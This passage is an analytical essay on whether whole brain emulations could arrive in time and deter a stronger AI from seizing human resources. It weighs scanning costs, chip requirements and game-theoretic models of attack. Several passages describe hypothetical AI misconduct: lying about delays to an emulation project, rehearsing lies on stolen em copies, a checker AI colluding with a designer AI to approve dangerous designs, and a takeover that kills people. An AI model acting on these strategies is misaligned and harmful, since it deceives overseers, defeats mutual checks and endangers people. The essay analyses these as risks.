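When Hanson summarised their disagreement in another Overcoming Bias post, he listed growth, docility and slavery as Caplan's main points and left this one out. His values may explain why it troubled him less. Asked to rate possible futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), he gave a 2 to humans continuing without AI until they died out naturally, a 5 to reaching the em stage, and a 4.9 to reaching it if biological humans went extinct a year later. Caplan, who published the answers on Econlib (2016), accused him of treating human extinction as a minor drawback of progress. Hanson replied in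 the comments that losing 0.1 was a huge harm because the total value of the future is huge. But by his scores, an em era that was certain to end in human extinction would still be far better than no em era.

After their debate on 17 October (The Soho Forum, 2016), Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. Two days after the debate, Hanson commented that he had meant to say "at most" 30%, but wasn't sure what he had said. An upper limit of 30% settles little of their disagreement, because with ten generations a year it would allow a risk of 3.5% in each, seven times what Caplan had assumed.

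In the TED talk, Hanson gave no figure and told his audience to worry more about what comes after the em era. He has suggested that the economy might then double within hours. A human who was 30 when the first ems arrived would be about 32 by then and have to live on her savings for the rest of her life.

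## Whether ems would exist in time and in sufficient numbers

Ems can protect human property only if they exist before non-em AI becomes strong enough to take it. If only a few dozen ems are running by then, they will have very little of the economic and political weight that Hanson's scenario gives them.

### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

The scan for an em has to record which neurons connect to which and how strongly. The software model has to capture how neurons respond to signals and how they change with experience. Engineers need the model to run the scan as a working mind, and without the scan they could at best run a generic brain rather than a particular person's.

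A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another. To trace them, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. They can also swell the tissue in a gel, which makes synapses large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope and lets technicians stain particular proteins.

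*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of scanning one human brain. Today's electron microscopes would need about 190,000 machine-years, at around $100 billion. Swelling the tissue could reduce this to about 16,000 machine-years and $4 billion, but only if engineers combine it with faster microscopes that don't yet have fine enough resolution. Finishing within a year would take about 16,000 of those microscopes.

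Software then has to follow each neuron through the images, and people have to correct its mistakes. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people. Max Schons, who led the project behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that Google Research has since released a tracing tool that reduces the human work about 80-fold. If the same reduction held for human tissue, a whole brain would still take almost two million people a year, though many experts expect software to take over most of that work soon.

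The rules that govern how neurons behave are probably harder to get than a scan of the brain. Neuroscientists have good equations for how a neuron reacts to its inputs within milliseconds. But memory and learning depend on slower changes, in which synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and neurons gain and lose connections over days and weeks. Researchers understand these changes much less well, partly because the methods that show a synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same synapse before and after it changes.

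Engineers could leave the slow changes out and freeze every connection as it was at the moment of the scan. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a lasting memory. If a woman told a frozen em of her daughter about her own illness, the em would forget within minutes, and it would take each call for the first since the scan. It might still love her, but it couldn't keep track of a plot against her land, keep a promise or earn a reputation with lenders. Social ties and shared law can do little to restrain an em that can't learn.

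The rules also have to be almost exactly right. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep change how people feel or learn by altering brain chemistry. djbinder therefore expects an em with slightly wrong rules to drift from its original, as a person might after long use of a drug. An em could start out loving its mother and stop because of an engineering error that nobody notices for months.

To find the rules, researchers could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them in a known way and then examine their molecules. The memo's rough estimate is $100 million for a million such measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need, because nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron.

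### How far the work has got

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of it. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In one experiment, researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled in ways the wiring diagram didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to.

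The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, crawls in a realistic zigzag, but its connections are fixed and it doesn't copy any particular worm. In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), scientists were still proposing the worm as a test bed for "a first actual attempt" at a model built up from molecules, wiring and neurons.

Fruit flies have about 140,000 neurons, and there are complete wiring diagrams of their brains. In 2024, a group at Berkeley turned one of these diagrams into a working model. When the researchers fed sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. But Schons points out that the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere. Unlike real flies, the model didn't fly, learn or sing.

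*What Is Brain Emulation?*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, claims in its headline that scientists have "uploaded" a fruit fly's brain, and credits a company called Eon Systems with mapping every neuron and running the brain in simulation. Even if Eon did exactly that, the result wouldn't be an upload in the sense that matters for ems. A wiring diagram comes from a dead animal and leaves out much of how each neuron responds and how its connections change, so modellers have to fill these in with general assumptions. An upload would have to keep what that particular fly had learned and go on learning. Researchers could test whether it kept earlier learning by training a fly to avoid a smell before scanning it, then checking whether the model avoided the smell too.

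Mammals are much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain researchers have densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, roughly 0.2% of the brain. People had long thought even this was impossible, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

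Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024 on 14,000 GPUs, processors that are also used to run AI. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of synapses. The simulation showed that computers can handle as many neurons as a human brain has, but it didn't reproduce anyone's mind.

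Researchers lack data most of all. Carboncopies, which maintains a roadmap for the field, calls recent advances in mapping brain structure extraordinary but says that recording from living brains remains difficult. Optical methods can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Recording a whole human brain would take about 17 trillion readings a second, by Schons's calculation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that data collection has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, reaching 17 trillion would take about 85 years, and physical limits may make it impossible. Researchers hope instead to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, and then to apply this to scans of larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative.

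### Would ems or AGI come first?

Schons's optimistic guess is that the first convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He thinks the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years and the costs could easily be ten times higher. He also expects the first models to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic human brain would have no original and no mother to phone, so it wouldn't be an em. Sandberg's median date for the technology is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

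Forecasts of AGI also vary widely. djbinder expects it within 20 years and probably within five to ten, so most likely between 2031 and 2036. That is more than a decade before even Schons's optimistic date. One opponent of brain emulation research thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, but assumes that nobody else agrees. That would put AGI after 2046, around when Schons's first generic emulation might appear. Even then, ems of particular people would come first only if AGI took considerably longer or the neuroscience went unusually well. Hanson's scenario, in which ems arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability, looks unlikely on either forecast.

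AGI might speed up the neuroscience. Schons doubts that AI will help as much as some people hope, because the slowest steps involve handling tissue and waiting for chemistry. djbinder agrees about the tissue but thinks very capable AI would remove most of the other obstacles. Learning the rules would then take 3 to 12 months, since neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Testing the method on a mouse and then scanning a human would take another 2 to 4 months each. The whole process might take six months if everything worked the first time, but over a year is more realistic.

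Whether that delay matters depends on how soon an AI tries to take human resources. Ems could still arrive in time if AGI systems follow instructions for several years first, but they will be too late if the attempt comes within months.

If AGI comes before ems, non-em AI will probably build the ems by tracing the neurons, working out the rules they follow and writing the software. An AI that wanted to take humans' resources could alter the ems before they were first run, or delay the project and lie about why. Humans would need strong evidence that the AI was trustworthy before they relied on its ems, and with that evidence, they would have less need of the ems.

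In the memo's most favourable case, governments recognise the danger and halt further AI development worldwide while scientists finish the first ems. If finishing them takes 12 months and the halt has a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, the halt has about a 35% chance of lasting long enough. djbinder estimates a 10% chance that ems would be useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance that such a halt is geopolitically possible. That makes 1% overall, though both numbers are guesses.

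### How many ems could run, and how fast

djbinder measures the computing power an em needs in H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. The calculation starts from a model in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. One em would need about 200,000 chips for the arithmetic alone. But most neurons fire only a few times a second, so over 99.9% of those updates just confirm that nothing has happened. If the software updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, far fewer chips can do the arithmetic, and memory becomes the limit. The state of all the synapses, including what they need for learning, takes up about 3.5 million gigabytes. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that fills about 44,000 chips.

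The memo rounds this to 40,000 chips per em and treats it as the pessimistic estimate. The central estimate of 20,000 and the optimistic estimate of 10,000 both assume that engineers can delete the weakest synapses without harming the em, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. At $2 per chip per hour, running an em would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour.

Twenty million H100s would therefore run between 500 and 2,000 ems if they did nothing else. The world probably has more chips than that now. The chip numbers below come from the memo, which bases them on a forecast rather than a count. They cover all AI chips, expressed as the equivalent number of H100s.

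| End of year | H100-equivalents | Ems on all of them | Ems on 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 450–1,800 | 4–18 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 1,000–4,000 | 10–40 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 2,500–10,000 | 25–100 |

At the central estimate of $40,000 an hour, running one em costs about $350 million a year. Hanson's economy can't start at that price, because nobody would pay $40,000 for an hour of work that a human does for $200. Costs would have to fall 200-fold just to match the human. If they halved every two years, that would take about 15 years, and other AI would also get cheaper in that time. The chips that run one em could already run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

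High costs would also limit how many people could be scanned. If each scan costs billions of dollars, the first ems might be copies of only ten people. If each of those people had 150 friends and relatives, at most 1,500 humans would have a direct tie to an em.

The chips also limit speed. The model moves forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each step and need 11 just to update the neurons. At ten times human speed, they have only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough. At Hanson's 1,000 times, they would have a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres, so a signal might not get across the building in time.

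Slower ems would have some advantages for humans. At five times human speed, an em whose mother phones every Sunday would wait five weeks between calls, instead of the 19 years it would wait at about 1,000 times human speed. A 25-year em generation would last five calendar years, so Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation would be about 0.1% per calendar year. But these ems would have much less time to notice and respond to a threat from a fast non-em AI.

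These estimates have had little outside scrutiny. djbinder wrote the memo with the help of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and says that Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed chip calculations. Seth Herd, a reader who agreed with the conclusions, said that almost nobody was reading the memo. Schons also estimates 20,000 GPUs for a human brain, but assumes the simplest possible model neurons, so the memo's figure, which is for more realistic neurons, may be too low.

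It could also be far too high. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that about 10^15 operations a second might be enough to do what the brain does, which is roughly the peak speed of one H100. If engineers could compress an em that much without losing the person, 40 million chips might run up to 40 million ems. Hanson's cheap, fast ems would need this kind of compression or chips designed specifically for brain emulation, and nobody has demonstrated either at the scale of a human brain.

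### Could imitations of people do the job instead?

Language models can already imitate particular people, and the chips needed to run one em could run more than a thousand such imitations, so the imitations would be available in time and in large numbers. But to replace ems, they would have to act as the people they imitate would when humans were in danger.

An imitation, like the model trained on a diary, has to fill in whatever its data leave out. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* predicts that it will fail in situations unlike those in its data. An engineer's emails, for example, would include nothing similar to an AI system seizing the world's farmland.

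You could test an imitation by asking it and the person it imitates the same questions. People don't always give the same answer twice, so a fair benchmark is how often the person repeats her own answers. To use invented numbers, if she repeats 80% of her answers two weeks later and the imitation matches 60% of them, it is three-quarters as good at predicting her answers as she is. But even a perfect score would be little evidence that the imitation would protect anyone because, as Caplan said of surveys, answers may not predict behaviour. A better test would be whether the imitation gives up something it values to keep a promise, but it isn't clear what a language model could lose.

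Imitations also rely on the same kind of AI they would have to restrain. Imitations of a million different people might all run on one language model. If that model turned against humans, or its owner retrained it, they could all change sides at once. Ems could be vulnerable to tampering too, but their characters would come from different human brains.

Imitations might still be useful as agents. For example, a language model that knew a woman's affairs, even if it didn't resemble her, could watch for laws that threatened her property and file objections faster than she could read them.

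Some researchers hope to build something between an imitation and an em by training AI on large amounts of brain recordings until it can predict what a person would do over the next few seconds or minutes. The model would learn from the person's brain activity as well as their words. But the opponent of emulation research who forecasts slow AGI thinks that a one-minute human would be about as useful as a modern language model, for much the same reasons. Like a frozen em, it would also forget each conversation.

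Engineers could also train a cheaper model to imitate a full em, although they would need an em first. djbinder thinks this might work well for the em's next few seconds of behaviour but is much less confident about months or years. To learn how the em's beliefs change over a decade, engineers might have to run it through ten subjective years. At five times human speed and $350 million a year, this would take two years and cost $700 million. Engineers would also be making a person live through those ten years to produce training data.

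### Could the research itself be harmful?

The opponent mainly argues that brain emulation research hastens the danger that ems are supposed to prevent. On this view, a complete human emulation would be very good for humanity, but getting 5% to 95% of the way there would be quite bad. Scientists will be able to emulate parts of a brain, such as a patch of cortex that learns as real cortex does, long before they can emulate a whole person. AI companies could then take the patch, make it many times larger and train it like any other AI.

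An incomplete emulation would probably be dangerous, because it is easier to copy what makes a brain capable than what makes a person decent. Machine learning could make this worse. Researchers can train a model to stand in for parts of the brain they lack data about, but this may make the emulation more capable without making it more human. A project could try to keep its partial results secret, but that is hard when many scientists have to work on it for many years.

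How much this matters depends on how much AI developers would gain from neuroscience. djbinder estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21%, or less than a day per year of AI progress. If there is also a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves AI developers five years, neuroscience's share rises to 10%, and the effect rises to about two and a half days. By comparison, the same $100 million might shorten the wait for ems after AGI by about nine days. The opponent thinks AI has gained little from neuroscience so far only because neuroscience hasn't got very far. If that is right, past gains are a poor guide to how much a successful emulation project would help AI developers.

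Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for ideas about making AI kind, partly agrees. If he knew no details of a brain emulation project, he would guess, without much confidence, that it was harmful. But he is enthusiastic about mapping the wiring of whole brains. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which thousands of small studies already examine, so AI developers would learn little from a complete map that they couldn't learn elsewhere.

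Byrnes is more interested in the parts of the brain that produce innate drives. They consist of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterise only about ten a year, so at this rate the work would take centuries. A map could show which groups to study first, which might help engineers give AI something like compassion. The opponent doubts that the benefit would be large and notes that a project to emulate a whole human would map the cortex too.

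Byrnes, however, considers it impractical to emulate a brain without understanding it, and compares this to running a video game by simulating every transistor in the machine. He says even the fastest modern computer couldn't run *Pong*, a game from 1972, in real time that way. If he is right, this research can do more for people who fear AI by making AI kinder than by producing ems.

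## Whether ems could deter AI systems stronger than they are

A non-em AI that is stronger than humans and ems together has to decide whether to try to take control and, if it wins, whether to leave people alive. Ems could affect the first decision by making an attack riskier or less rewarding. They would have much less influence over the second, because by then they might have lost too.

### A minimal model of the decision to attack

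Suppose an AI values complete victory at 1, defeat at 0, and sharing the world peacefully with humans and ems at *s*. If its chance of winning is *q*, an attack is worth *q* on average, so it attacks when *q* is greater than *s*. With *s* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.8, it attacks, and ems can deter it only by bringing *q* below 0.6. The numbers used with this model are illustrative.

Joseph Carlsmith makes a similar comparison in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He assumes that an AI seeks to take over only if doing so is rational from its own perspective, which requires at least some realistic chance of success. In the model, *q* is therefore the AI's own estimate. Ems do not deter an AI with strength they hide from it, and an overconfident AI may attack ems that could beat it.

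Suppose the AI's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's combined strength. An AI four times as strong as humanity then has an 80% chance. To deter it, ems would need to be more than one and two-thirds times as strong as humanity if they all sided with humans, or more than ten times as strong if they split evenly between the two sides. Against an AI 99 times as strong as humanity, ems would need to be about 65 times as strong as humanity, even if they all sided with humans.

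The value of peace matters just as much. A commenter on Carlsmith's framework guesses that a powerful AI would value its "best benign alternatives" at very close to zero, because its values would hardly overlap with ours and people couldn't credibly promise to share power. If *s* were 0.01, ems would have to cut the AI's chance of winning to 1%, which they could do only if they were much stronger than the AI. But *s* measures how much the AI values its share, and that may have little to do with the share's size. An AI that wanted only to run one laboratory forever could get nearly everything it wants from a tiny part of the world. Ems make a difference between these extremes, when the AI places some value on peace but not quite enough to choose it without them.

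Ems could also deter an attack that they would probably lose, by threatening to destroy what the AI wants. If a war would reduce the value of victory from 1 to 0.7, attacking with an 80% chance of winning is worth only 0.56, which is less than 0.6. This threat works best on an AI that cares about what it can do on Earth in the next few years. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, a civilisation from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and each few years of delay puts about one more out of reach. A patient AI set back 20 years by a war might therefore lose a handful of galaxies, or roughly a billionth of what it hoped to gain.

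Bargaining theory suggests that such threats also weaken as AI improves. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI that doesn't care about people and asks when it would still leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. It does so only if the share of resources they need for this is smaller than what the AI would lose without human cooperation plus what it would lose in a conflict, with both losses measured as fractions of what the AI can produce.

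Mohseni doesn't discuss ems, but an invented example shows how they might affect deterrence. Suppose humans need 10% of resources, and the AI would lose 4% of its output without their help and 3% in a conflict with them. The total loss of 7% is too small to deter the AI from taking those resources. Ems who could do another 5% of damage would raise the total to 12%, which is enough. But if the AI's output then grew tenfold and the damage stayed the same, the loss from conflict would shrink from 8% to 0.8%, and the total would fall to 4.8%. Ems could keep deterring the AI only if the damage they could do grew as fast as its output.

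### What ems could add, and how an AI could use them

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with only human-level skills could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. He estimates that whoever trains the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware. Ems that needed few chips could add to humanity's numbers in the same way. But the first ems would need so many chips that, even if ems and non-em AI each had half the world's supply, the AI copies would outnumber the ems by more than a thousand to one.

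Where ems work may matter more than how many there are. In Karnofsky's scenario, rebellious AI systems need servers that people can't switch off. They might get these by recruiting human allies to rent property, or by appearing to work normally for the company that runs them. An em that managed the company's servers could check for this deception, and at five times human speed it would have 120 subjective hours to examine one day's records. Ems who ran power grids, banks or chip factories could also refuse to work for an AI that had seized them, which would hurt the AI until it could replace them.

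Ems don't catch diseases, so if an AI killed most humans with an engineered virus, the ems would still be running, and some might be able to retaliate. The AI would have to defeat both groups at about the same time. However, ems need electricity and working machines, and if humans were still doing the maintenance, killing the humans might soon stop the ems too.

An em's most obvious weakness is that it depends on hardware. An AI that seized the data centre running an em could delete it, or threaten to hurt copies of it unless the em cooperated.

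An AI could use a stolen copy of an em to learn how to deceive the original. Suppose an em guards the controls of a power grid, and an AI steals a copy. The AI can try ten thousand lies on the copy, restoring it to the same state after each attempt, until one persuades it to give the AI access to the controls. It then tells that lie to the real guard. Nobody can rehearse on a human guard this way. If the guard's clan holds similar jobs, the same lie may work on most of its members. Clans could reduce the danger by mixing guards from different clans and requiring several to agree, but they would also have to keep their files secret from an AI that might be much better at breaking into computers than they were at protecting them.

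Ems might be more useful earlier, as inspectors who stop dangerous AI systems from spreading. Mohseni also considers a population of AI systems in which those that keep more resources multiply faster. Systems that leave something for humans are at a disadvantage unless inspectors catch and punish the others often enough. Suppose the considerate systems leave humans 5% of their resources, and inspectors catch 20% of the selfish ones and take 40% of what they hold. The selfish systems lose 8% on average, so they die out. But if the inspectors come from the same AI population, some of them will be selfish too. Once more than 37.5% of the population is selfish, inspectors catch so few offenders that the selfish systems take over.

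Mohseni therefore recommends choosing inspectors from outside the AI population. Ems would meet this condition and, unlike humans, might be able to work at close to the AI's speed. They could still miss more as the AI systems became better at hiding, and they would be no use if those systems could edit them.

### Why fear of ems could bring an attack forward

An AI might attack ems because they could become dangerous later, so growth meant to deter a war could provoke one. Suppose the AI values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and peace at 0.6. If its chance of winning today is 0.5, it has no reason to attack. It then learns that the number of ems is doubling every month, and it expects a 30% chance that they will eventually take everything from it. Peace is now worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the AI, so it prefers to attack, which is still worth 0.5.

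Humans and ems could increase an AI's incentive to fight by planning a first strike. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Trust and cooperation aren't stable if the AI has a net incentive to fight or is indifferent, because people then do better by trying to shut it down first. If the AI expects them to try, its incentive to fight grows.

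An AI that expects to gain strength faster than ems has a reason to wait rather than attack immediately. In the model, an AI that starts as strong as humans and ems combined has a 50% chance of winning. If it grows 10% stronger each month relative to them, its chance passes 60% in the fifth month. But waiting may only postpone the attack. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith considers humans sharing power with AI systems that have already gained some of it against people's wishes. He thinks systems with long-term goals will probably have reasons to keep increasing their power.

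Ems and stronger AI systems might both accept limits if they could trust each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could reassure rivals who fear what it would do with very powerful AI. Credible restraint may be enough to avert a preventive war if the rivals are unsure of American intentions, but it is much harder to achieve if they are confident that the United States would overpower them. Ems might similarly agree to limit their numbers and let a non-em AI check their hardware. They could also offer saved copies of their leaders for the AI to question, though the AI could use them to practise deceiving those leaders.

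If ems fail to deter an attack, their involvement could also lead to more human deaths. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ems reduce the chance of an attack from 90% to 50%, but an attack kills 60% of humans instead of 25% because the AI faces a harder fight. The expected share of humans killed rises from 22.5% to 30%, even though an attack is less likely. Humans could be confident of gaining from ems' help only if ems were strong enough to prevent most attacks.

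### What happens to humans after a takeover

In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction.

The AI might kill some people to win or keep power. Greenblatt guesses that this would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of causing extinction, assuming that industry doesn't cause it. Resource expansion might kill the rest by destroying what they need to live, and he gives this a 15% chance of causing extinction. The AI might also actively want people dead, or want to change them so much that they are no longer the same people. He gives this a 4% chance of causing extinction. If the three risks were independent, the total would be about 22.5%, close to his overall guess.

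He is relatively hopeful about surviving the expansion because even preserving the Earth would probably require an AI to give up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The loss would come mainly from delay, which he estimates at less than three years, and probably less than one, if the AI did more of its building in space. Keeping people in shelters while industry ruined the Earth would require the AI to give up even less.

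Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and an 80% chance that a slight motive is enough, so the chance that humans survive for this reason is about 70%. The AI might care a little about people itself. It might also expect a reward from someone who does, such as an alien civilisation it meets later, or one it can never contact but whose choices it can predict. Bargaining without contact in this way is called acausal trade.

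After discussing the notes with readers, he became somewhat less optimistic. He gave about a 35% chance that the AI itself cares enough about human survival to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on it. He gave trade a 75% chance of providing such a motive, as long as the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35%.

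One reader objected that an AI can care slightly about people and still give them nothing. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of their pantry with apples. With 4 billion galaxies within reach, a billionth is four galaxies, and an AI might have something it would much rather do with them. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a small fraction of one's resources even after learning how much that fraction could buy. He thinks people who came across a planet of aliens wouldn't kill them to gain a little more matter. Whether AI systems would have this kind of motive depends on how training shapes them, and neither he nor his critics can show what motives it will produce.

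Another reader argued that an AI only slightly stronger than humanity would have good reason to kill nearly everyone, because survivors might launch missiles, sabotage its factories or build a rival. Greenblatt pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. But people who seize a government usually need a population to rule, and an AI with enough robots doesn't. The reader's objection is strongest when the two sides are close in power, which is also when ems could help humans most.

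A third objection is that an AI could use the matter in and around human bodies for computing. One commenter used a rough lower limit on how much computing a kilogram of matter could do to calculate that the matter needed to keep a person comfortable for one second could instead do as much computing as all of today's computers would do in 3 billion years. The commenter concluded that an AI with a use for that much computing wouldn't leave people in their bodies.

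### Why ems would have to be among the winners

If a non-em AI has taken all power, ems can't stop it from using the land humans live on. It can take or replace anything they might withhold, and they can't credibly threaten to retaliate once they have lost the means to do it. They could still ask it to spare their families, but their families could make the same request without them.

Ems could still protect humans from a stronger AI if they kept a small share of power. Suppose they end up with a thousandth of all resources and saving the Earth takes a billionth. They would need to use only a millionth of what they own. They could do this without defeating the AI or persuading it to care about people, as long as it continued to respect their property and they cared enough about humans to spend a tiny part of it on them.

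This may be the most promising way for ems to help humans against a stronger AI, because they could do it by negotiating a small share of resources before the fighting starts. Greenblatt's estimates don't include this case. The help would also have to come quickly. Ems who secured a thousandth of distant galaxies but nothing on Earth might own thousands of times what it would take to save humans, yet be unable to use any of it before the oceans boiled.

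### Scanning as a substitute for sparing bodies

An AI with only a slight wish to preserve humanity could scan everyone and then take the Earth, since it would give up less by emulating people than by keeping them alive in any other way Greenblatt considers. But he doesn't think a patient AI would give up much more in the long run by keeping people in their bodies. Either way, it would mainly face a short delay while it scanned people or gathered them into shelters. He expects an AI kind enough to keep people alive to care whether they consent, and he counts emulating someone as a death if they would reject it even on reflection.

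Other readers doubted that consent would protect many people. One thought an AI might judge that most people would prefer emulation after thinking about it for a month. It could also leave them only two options, a bare shelter or a virtual life a thousand times richer. Some people, especially those who believe in a soul, might prefer death to either.

An AI could use even fewer resources by storing the scans without running them. Greenblatt agrees that someone whose emulation never runs again is dead, but thinks running a few would take so few resources that an AI with any reason to run them would. If the AI keeps people only because somebody might pay for them, however, stored scans have an advantage, because it can sell them both to buyers who want living humans and to buyers who want an unchanged specimen.

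Scanning may not be the option that uses the fewest resources. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author suggests that a sufficiently stingy AI could skip scanning and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AI systems playing the parts of adults for the first generation. This might preserve a future for humanity, but everyone alive before the restart would die.

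An em that needs 20,000 chips uses far more energy than a human body, so for now an AI that wanted to save resources would leave people as they were. Scanning them instead becomes attractive only when ems need few resources to run. Unfortunately, the same has to be true before there can be enough ems to help humans much.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of possible victorious AIs would spare people in their bodies if they couldn't scan them. If they can, half of these AIs scan people instead, and so do another 10% of all victorious AIs, which would otherwise have let everyone die. The chance that people survive in some form rises from 50% to 60%, but the chance that they keep their bodies falls to 25%. Someone who regards an emulation of herself as herself might welcome the change, but someone who doesn't would consider her chance of survival halved.

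This effect weakens the claim that ems protect biological humans, but it isn't a strong reason to avoid developing ems, because a superhuman AI could probably invent scanning by itself. Earlier work on ems would matter most if the AI were in a hurry, since an existing method could save it months of research. A society that had already accepted ems as the same people as their originals would also find it harder to argue that scanning everyone amounts to killing them.

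### Would stronger AI systems leave ems out of their bargains?

Humans might hope that rival AI systems would restrain each other, and that ems could help one side in return for protection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, thinks the AI systems would make peace among themselves and leave humans out.

Yudkowsky argues that two superintelligences with different goals could each gain by dividing the universe instead of fighting over it, but only if each can rely on the other to keep the agreement. He expects them to solve this by examining each other's code to work out what the other will do, so they wouldn't need a court or a history of honest dealing. Humans can't reason reliably about such code, so they can't tell which promises will be kept and can't make their own behaviour depend on it. He thinks that in a world with 20 superintelligences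 and humanity, the 20 would naturally cooperate with each other and exclude humanity.

This would also defeat attempts to make AI systems guard one another. Suppose people ask one AI to design a machine and a second to check the design for hidden dangers. If the designer can credibly promise the checker half of whatever it gains, the checker approves a dangerous design. The two AIs may want completely different things, but each may still prefer half the universe to what humans would give it.

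Because ems are software too, a superintelligence could study an em's files and test its copies, and might learn exactly which promises the em would keep and when it was bluffing. The em would understand the superintelligence's code hardly better than a human would, so it would have to trust the AI's assurances without being able to check them. The AI would also have little reason to offer ems anything unless leaving them out would harm its own interests.

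The economist Henry Thompson offers the best available reply in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He argues that even an AI that doesn't care about people and is too strong for any government to punish may leave them something if it wants what they will produce in the future.

If there are several such AI systems, people can move part of their production from one that takes too much to one that takes less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI could either take 100 this year and 10 a year after people move away, or take 40 every year and have them stay. Taking 40 is better for the AI if it values each year's gains at more than two-thirds of the previous year's. Ems might find it easier to leave than humans do, since a farmer can't take her land with her but an em can be sent as data. An em's state fills about 3.5 million gigabytes, which would take a little over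 three days to send at 100 gigabits a second.

If people can't leave, a patient AI may still take only part of what they produce, because they would produce less if it took everything. Thompson compares such an AI to a rational autocrat who taxes subjects every year instead of plundering them once. If the AI has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on, so it has to pay them in advance to get more. On this account, the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can't punish or escape.

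Thompson's reply is weaker in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the AI systems cooperate and nobody gains by moving from one to another. There he appeals to a patient autocrat, who needs productive subjects. If the AI could take the 100 and then use the land itself to earn 50 a year, it would never settle for taxes of 40, however patient it was. Like Salib and Goldstein, Thompson thinks human work might stay valuable to a much more capable AI, but the work would have to be worth more than the resources people use. Ems could meet this condition for longer than humans, so a bargain might include ems and leave humans out.

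Humans would then depend on how ems used their bargaining position. Mohseni similarly argues that a law can protect people who have lost all leverage only if someone enforces it, so their protection depends on whether the enforcer cares about them. If ems enforced the law, their family ties and scruples could matter a great deal, but they would also have to remain strong enough to enforce it.

### What comes after ems

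In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expected that even if ems came first, more efficient non-em AI would probably follow, which is a reason to doubt that ems would stay strong. An em has to run a close copy of a brain that evolved to keep a body alive, whereas engineers who design AI from scratch can leave out whatever a particular job doesn't need.

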